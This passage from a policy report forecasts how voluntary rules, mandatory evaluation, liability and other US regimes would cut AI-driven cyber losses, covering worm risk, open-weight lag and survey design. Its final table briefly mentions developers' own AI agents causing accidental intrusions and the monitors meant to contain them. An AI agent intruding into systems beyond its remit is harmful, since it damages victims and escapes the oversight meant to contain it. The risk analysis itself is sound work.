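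| Effectiveness | 0.3 to 0.8 | $8.4 billion to $22.4 billion |
| Substitution | 0.9 to 0.2 | $4.2 billion to $33.6 billion |
| AI-driven losses without safeguards | $20 billion to $200 billion | $3.4 billion to $33.6 billion |

The last row takes 20% of the lower and upper bounds of GovAI's 90% interval. It changes the dollar amounts a great deal but not the ranking of the regimes, because it multiplies every regime's saving by the same number.

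The ranking is also fairly stable if the forecaster uses the same substitution for each regime. If 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 are equally likely, mandatory evaluation avoids 1.75 times as much loss as voluntary rules at each value. But a simulation that drew a separate value for each regime would put voluntary rules ahead in three of the nine combinations, such as 0.2 for voluntary rules and 0.6 for mandatory evaluation. Separate draws would exaggerate the uncertainty about the ranking, because the quality of open-weight models depends only slightly on which American law passes.

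In a published sensitivity analysis of their nine attack models, SaferAI's researchers measured how far the spread of possible losses shifted once they knew the value of one factor. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty. Their models have no substitution factor. Substitution stands out in this forecast partly because its range is the widest, and that range is a judgment. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends focusing research where it would most reduce uncertainty about the total. Based on the numbers here, that would mean studying what criminals do after a model refuses them or a developer closes their account.

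A rule can also affect defenders, who protect against the full $500 billion baseline, five times the AI-driven part. If mandatory evaluation slows them enough to raise that baseline by 1%, it adds $5 billion a year in losses, which offsets most of its $7.2 billion gain over voluntary rules. An increase of 1.44% would cancel the gain.

Slower defenders would have little effect on individuals' losses, which are mostly fraud. Applying the 1% only to the $200 billion of business losses gives a cost of $2 billion. If the law instead gave defenders early access and lowered the whole baseline by 1%, the gain over voluntary rules would rise to $12.2 billion. Nobody has measured this effect, so a forecaster should at least run the calculation both for a law that slows defenders and for one that helps them.

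### Adding the chance of a worm

The $100 billion covers routine crime, and a worm needs its own calculation. Halstead and Righetti use a cost of $10 billion to $100 billion in one of their estimates. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, can turn this range into an average. It allows for a few worms that cost far more than the rest. If 90% of the probability lies inside the range and 5% on either side, then:

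**Median = √(10 × 100) = $31.6 billion**

**Spread of the logarithm, σ = ln(100 ÷ 10) ÷ (2 × 1.645) = 0.70**

**Mean = median × e^(σ² ÷ 2) = $31.6 billion × 1.28 ≈ $40 billion**

The costliest 5% of worms, those above $100 billion, account for about 17% of that mean.

Assuming that AI helped many hackers write elite exploits and that developers released that AI openly, the experts surveyed gave a median probability of 41% for a $10 billion worm, and the superforecasters gave 15%.

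| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a worm in a year | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage | $16.4 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Expected damage if a rule halves the probability | $8.2 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Expected damage without further AI progress | about $4.7 billion | about $2 billion |

An AI rule would have to be very effective to halve the probability, because a state could release a worm without help from AI. By the experts' estimates, the rule would have to remove 70% of the risk that AI adds, and by the superforecasters' estimates, 75%. The halving is also an assumption, because respondents did not agree on the size of the reduction.

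The top row also applies only if the condition about AI holds. If a forecaster gives that condition a 30% chance for 2027, expected damage is 0.3 × $16.4 billion + 0.7 × $4.7 billion = $8.2 billion using the experts' figures, and $3.2 billion using the superforecasters' figures.

Some published estimates are higher than these numbers and others are lower. For a world without further AI progress, Halstead and Righetti calculated $2.4 billion and $1 billion from the same cost range, about half the figures in the bottom row. Their figures are lower partly because they are medians, which are below means when a few outcomes are very large. Their 90% interval for experts, $470 million to $12 billion, includes the $4.7 billion.

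The respondents' own totals with AI uplift, $67 billion and $33 billion, are at least four times the results here. They could count several worms in a year and gave some weight to damage in the trillions. Raising the top of the cost range to $150 billion increases the mean to $54 billion and the two results to $22 billion and $8 billion, which closes little of the gap.

The next table adds the tail saving to the routine saving, using the full 41% and 15%.

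| Avoided each year, in billions of dollars | Routine losses only | Rule also halves the experts' probability | Rule also halves the superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary rules | 9.6 | 17.8 | 12.6 |
| Mandatory evaluation | 16.8 | 25.0 | 19.8 |
| Liability | 16.0 | 24.2 | 19.0 |

With the experts' figures, voluntary rules that halve the chance of a worm avoid more losses than mandatory evaluation that leaves that chance unchanged, but with the superforecasters' figures they avoid fewer. Voluntary rules could plausibly have a larger effect on worms than a law if all the leading developers kept their best hacking models from the public and the law focused on paperwork. Anthropic, for example, restricted Mythos although no law required it.

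Average losses are a poor guide to the worst years. If mandatory evaluation is in force and the yearly chance of a worm is 20.5%, half the experts' figure, AI-driven losses would average $83.2 billion + $8.2 billion = $91.4 billion a year. But in about four years out of five, losses would be $83.2 billion. In the fifth, a worm would raise them to about $123 billion, or to more than $183 billion if it were among the costliest 5%. An insurer that budgeted $91.4 billion every year would have too much money in most years and far too little in a year with a worm.

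SaferAI's researchers suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a stated amount. Using the experts' figures, the chance of a worm that costs over $100 billion is 41% × 5%, or about 2% a year. A rule that halves that chance lowers it to about 1%. A forecast can report this probability next to the average. The experts' ranges in the SaferAI studies cannot replace it, because they describe uncertainty about the average, not how much losses vary from year to year.

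### Start dates and the open-weight lag

The savings so far assume that a rule is in full effect for the whole year. If voluntary rules apply from January 2027 and a mandatory evaluation law takes full effect on 1 July 2028, they avoid $39.6 billion of routine losses from 2027 to 2029, compared with $28.8 billion under voluntary rules alone. If the law takes full effect only on 1 March 2029, the total falls to $34.8 billion. A law in full effect for all three years would avoid $50.4 billion, so the March 2029 date loses nearly three quarters of what the law could have added to the savings from voluntary rules.

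Substitution also changes over time. When a dangerous model first appears, attackers have nothing equally good to switch to. Suppose substitution is 0.2 until somebody publishes an equivalent open-weight model and 0.8 afterwards. Mandatory evaluation then avoids $2.8 billion a month in losses before that date and $0.7 billion a month after it. The table shows the total over the first two years after the dangerous model appears.

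| When the law takes effect | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 8 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model appears | $25.2 billion | $33.6 billion | $42.0 billion |
| 6 months later | $12.6 billion | $16.8 billion | $25.2 billion |
| 12 months later | $8.4 billion | $8.4 billion | $8.4 billion |

If open-weight models take eight months to catch up and a law is already in force, the saving averages $16.8 billion a year, the same as in the first table. On these assumptions, a constant substitution of 0.6 is therefore equivalent to an eight-month lag. A four-month lag corresponds to 0.7, and a twelve-month lag to 0.5.

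Voluntary rules in force from the start can avoid more losses than a mandatory law that arrives six months late. With a 4-month lag, the voluntary rules avoid $14.4 billion over the two years, more than the late law does. With a 12-month lag, they avoid $24 billion, almost as much as the late law. This is an argument for keeping voluntary restrictions while Congress works on a law, since the two are compatible.

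The table follows a single model. If better models keep appearing and attackers need the newest one, each release starts a new lag, so the law keeps more of its value. The law loses most of its value after the first lag if older abilities are good enough, as they seem to be for phishing and attacks on badly defended shops.

The length of the forecast also matters. Halstead and Righetti suggest that developers who set danger thresholds should count expected damage only up to about 6 to 12 months after release. If open-weight models lag by 12 months, that period would leave out everything that happens after they catch up, and a temporary restriction would look as good as a permanent one.

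### A comparison from biosecurity

The closest published comparison of one risk with and without safeguards concerns biological weapons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3% at baseline and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Even with that AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if developers had to keep their models closed and guard them against misuse, and suppliers of synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders.

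AI adds 0.95 percentage points in this example, and the measures remove 0.85 points, or 89% of that increase. The cyber regimes in the first table remove 10% to 17% of AI-driven losses. Reaching 89% with the same formula would require coverage and effectiveness of at least 89% each and substitution of no more than 11%.

The screening rule makes the difference more plausible. Someone who wants to make a virus generally has to obtain physical material, whichever AI model gives the instructions, so a check on suppliers is hard to avoid by switching models, whereas a hacker needs no comparable material. The experts may also be too optimistic about safeguards, and there are no outcomes to test their forecasts against. The study supports the method better than it supports any number in the cyber forecast.

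The survey's respondents held AI's abilities fixed while they judged the measures, so doubts about when AI would gain those abilities didn't affect the comparison. Such doubts can be large. Most of the experts expected the abilities between 2030 and 2040, yet the Forecasting Research Institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 could already match a top team of virologists on one of the tests by April 2025. A cyber survey should likewise state the ability as given and ask separately when it will arrive.

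### Getting the inputs from forecasters

Few people have a ready opinion about "substitution", so the survey should ask a concrete question, such as "If a developer closes the accounts of 100 ransomware gangs, what share of the damage they would otherwise have done over the next year will they still do with other tools?" Respondents should answer separately for amateurs, criminal gangs and states, and again for worms. They can give ranges and revise them after discussion, as the experts in the SaferAI study did.

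They should give their first answers before seeing anyone else's numbers. SaferAI's researchers worry that experts who review a finished model drift towards the values already in it, and a respondent who has seen the 0.6 in the first table could do the same. Planting mistakes is one way to test a reviewer's independence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes sending a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which had been falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, but it is easy to repeat.

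Respondents should also see what their answers imply. Someone who gives 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 might be surprised that the rule avoids only 16.8% of losses. Halstead and Righetti calculated each respondent's expected worm damage from the probabilities they gave, and let them change the result if it didn't match their beliefs. For a policy survey, it would be better to ask which inputs respondents want to change, since a corrected total doesn't show where the disagreement lies.

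The forecaster has to multiply each person's answers before averaging across people. Suppose one expert gives a coverage of 0.9, an effectiveness of 0.8 and a substitution of 0.1, so the rule avoids 65% of losses. Another gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, so the rule avoids 1%. Their forecasts average 33%. Averaging the inputs first gives 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 17.5%, which doesn't follow from either expert's reasoning.

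### Scoring the forecasts later

If Congress passes a mandatory evaluation law, forecasts that assumed voluntary rules become void. A forecaster can then score well by predicting losses under the law, but that score can't confirm that the law saved $7.2 billion, because nobody will observe the same year without it.

For dollar amounts, the best target is a published figure such as the FBI's yearly total. One standard score for a 90% interval, where lower is better, is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Suppose one forecaster predicts $25 billion to $35 billion and another predicts $20 billion to $50 billion. If the FBI publishes $30 billion, they score 10 and 30, so the narrower forecast scores better. If it publishes $38 billion, the first scores 10 + 20 × 3 = 70 and the second still scores 30.

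The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. After a year without a worm, a forecast of 41% scores 0.17 and a forecast of 15% scores 0.02. After a year with a worm, they score 0.35 and 0.72.

One year's outcome would provide little evidence about which forecast is right, but five years without a worm would be about six times as likely if the true yearly chance were 15% as if it were 41%. These forecasts can be tested only in years when AI has the stated ability and developers release it openly, which governments and developers are trying to prevent. A survey should therefore also include a question about the chance of a worm whether or not those conditions are met.

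Questions that resolve within months would be more informative. Forecasters could predict when an open-weight model will match a named model on a specified hacking test, or how many gangs that lose their accounts will reappear with other tools. The answers would provide direct evidence about the lag and substitution, although investigators will miss some gangs that switch.

Experiments can help in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts with the result of a randomised trial of how language models affect laboratory skills. Superforecasters were more accurate than biosecurity and virology experts. Once respondents knew the result and each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together, though they could still be wrong.

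Respondents also said that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, the chance of an outbreak would be twice as high. Before a trial comparing hackers with and without AI, researchers could similarly ask survey respondents how its possible results would change their forecasts of cyber losses. The trial would then test within months how much AI helps hackers, but the link to losses would remain a judgment.

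### The regimes side by side

The last column rates the evidence that each regime reduces losses, which is often much weaker than the evidence that companies can comply with it.

| Regime | Factor it mainly changes | Speed of effect | Main way of failing | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary rules | Attackers' chance of success with the signatories' models | Immediate where safeguards exist | Developers who most need checks decline them | Weak: researchers have scored disclosure, not prevented attacks |
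| Release restrictions with early access for defenders | Chance of success, especially for worms | Weeks to months, fading as open-weight models catch up | Theft of the model, or an open-weight equivalent | Weak: a small survey agrees on the direction but not the size |
| Mandatory evaluation | Chance of success, and attempts while a release waits | A year or more after a law passes | The test misses the danger, or nobody acts on it | Weak: no study measures losses |
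| Incident reporting | Number of victims per campaign, and cost per success | Days after a report, once the duty is in force | Reports stay confidential and no defender gets a warning | Moderate for older notification laws, weak for AI |
| Liability | Developers' spending on safeguards, and who pays | Probably years | Victims can't prove the developer's role or collect damages | Very weak: older rights to sue show no clear effect |
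| Containment of developers' own agents | Number of accidental intrusions | As soon as a developer installs barriers and monitors | Staff let a test continue after an alert | Weak: a few incidents in one year, at one or two companies |
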